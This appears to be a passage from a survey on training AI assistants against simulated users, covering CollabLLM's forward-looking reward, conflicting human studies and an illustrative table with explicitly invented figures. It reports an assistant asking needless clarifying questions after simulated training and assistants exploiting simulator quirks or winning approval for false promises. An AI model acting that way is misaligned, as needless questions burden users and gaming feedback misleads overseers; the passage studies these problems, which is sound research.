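*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes "user language models", which learn to play the user's side of a conversation and match real users' behavior better than assistants told to role-play. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) revises the description of the user without changing the underlying models. Several simulators, each built on a different model, use the description to recreate a real conversation. A judge notes where the simulated user behaves differently from the real person, and another model rewrites the description to address the differences. This process can be repeated. Both methods correct how simulated users behave in conversation, but not predictions of what happens after someone acts on advice.

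### A forward-looking reward tested on real users

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant on simulated later turns of a conversation and then tested it with people. Their reward for a reply m is the average quality of the conversations that could follow:

reward(m) = average over simulated continuations of [task success + user experience].

GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns, and its prompt includes a known target, such as the correct solution to a math problem. The assistant is a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Task success measures how close the final result comes to the target. The user experience score combines a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is with a penalty for length.

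In one case, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. Another reply asked about the user's preferences first. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the code higher, but the forward-looking reward was higher for the questions because the simulated conversation that followed them led to a correct solution.

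Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original Llama model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It also saved time compared with a version of Llama instructed to ask clarifying questions.

An assistant trained on simulated conversations can therefore serve real users better. But the study with people does not show that looking ahead caused the improvement, because the other two assistants had no extra training. Wu and colleagues compared forward-looking rewards with immediate ones only in simulation. The forward-looking rewards did better there, but that could be partly because the assistant had adapted to GPT-4o-mini.

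Suh and colleagues followed the same study protocol as Wu and colleagues, but their role-playing simulator brought no improvement that people noticed. The two studies used different models, and Suh and colleagues based their reward only on language models' ratings, while Wu and colleagues also included known targets. The difference in rewards might explain the conflicting results, because a known target limits how much an assistant can gain from a simulated user's quirks, but neither study tested this.

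Training in simulation may also have made the assistant too ready to ask questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original Llama model, and in 28% of clear cases, up from about 10%. One participant in the writing study complained of having to repeat information. Simulated users never tire of answering, so a reward based on their replies could easily underestimate how much unnecessary questions burden real users.

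### The condition for simulation to help

A simulator can be worth using even if it is inaccurate and makes some ranking errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a simulator as safe only if it never reverses the true order of two policies. Human evaluators don't meet that standard either, so a developer choosing between simulated and human feedback needs to know which one's reversals do more harm. The harm depends on how often the worse advice is ranked higher and how much worse it is.

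The comparison also has to come after training. In these invented figures, each assistant trains against the feedback in its own row:

| Source of feedback | Before training: wrong choices × average loss | After training: wrong choices × average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate human ratings | 30% × 1 = 0.30 | 40% × 2 = 0.80 |
| Simulated consequences | 20% × 1 = 0.20 | 25% × 4 = 1.00 |

Before training, the simulator looks like the better choice. Training an assistant then makes both sources of feedback less reliable: people approve more false promises, and the simulator approves more plans with severe losses that it fails to predict. The simulator still makes fewer mistakes than people do, but its mistakes now do more total harm. Simulated feedback is an improvement only if the simulator's ranking errors, after an assistant has trained against it, harm people less than the errors of the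 evaluators it replaces.
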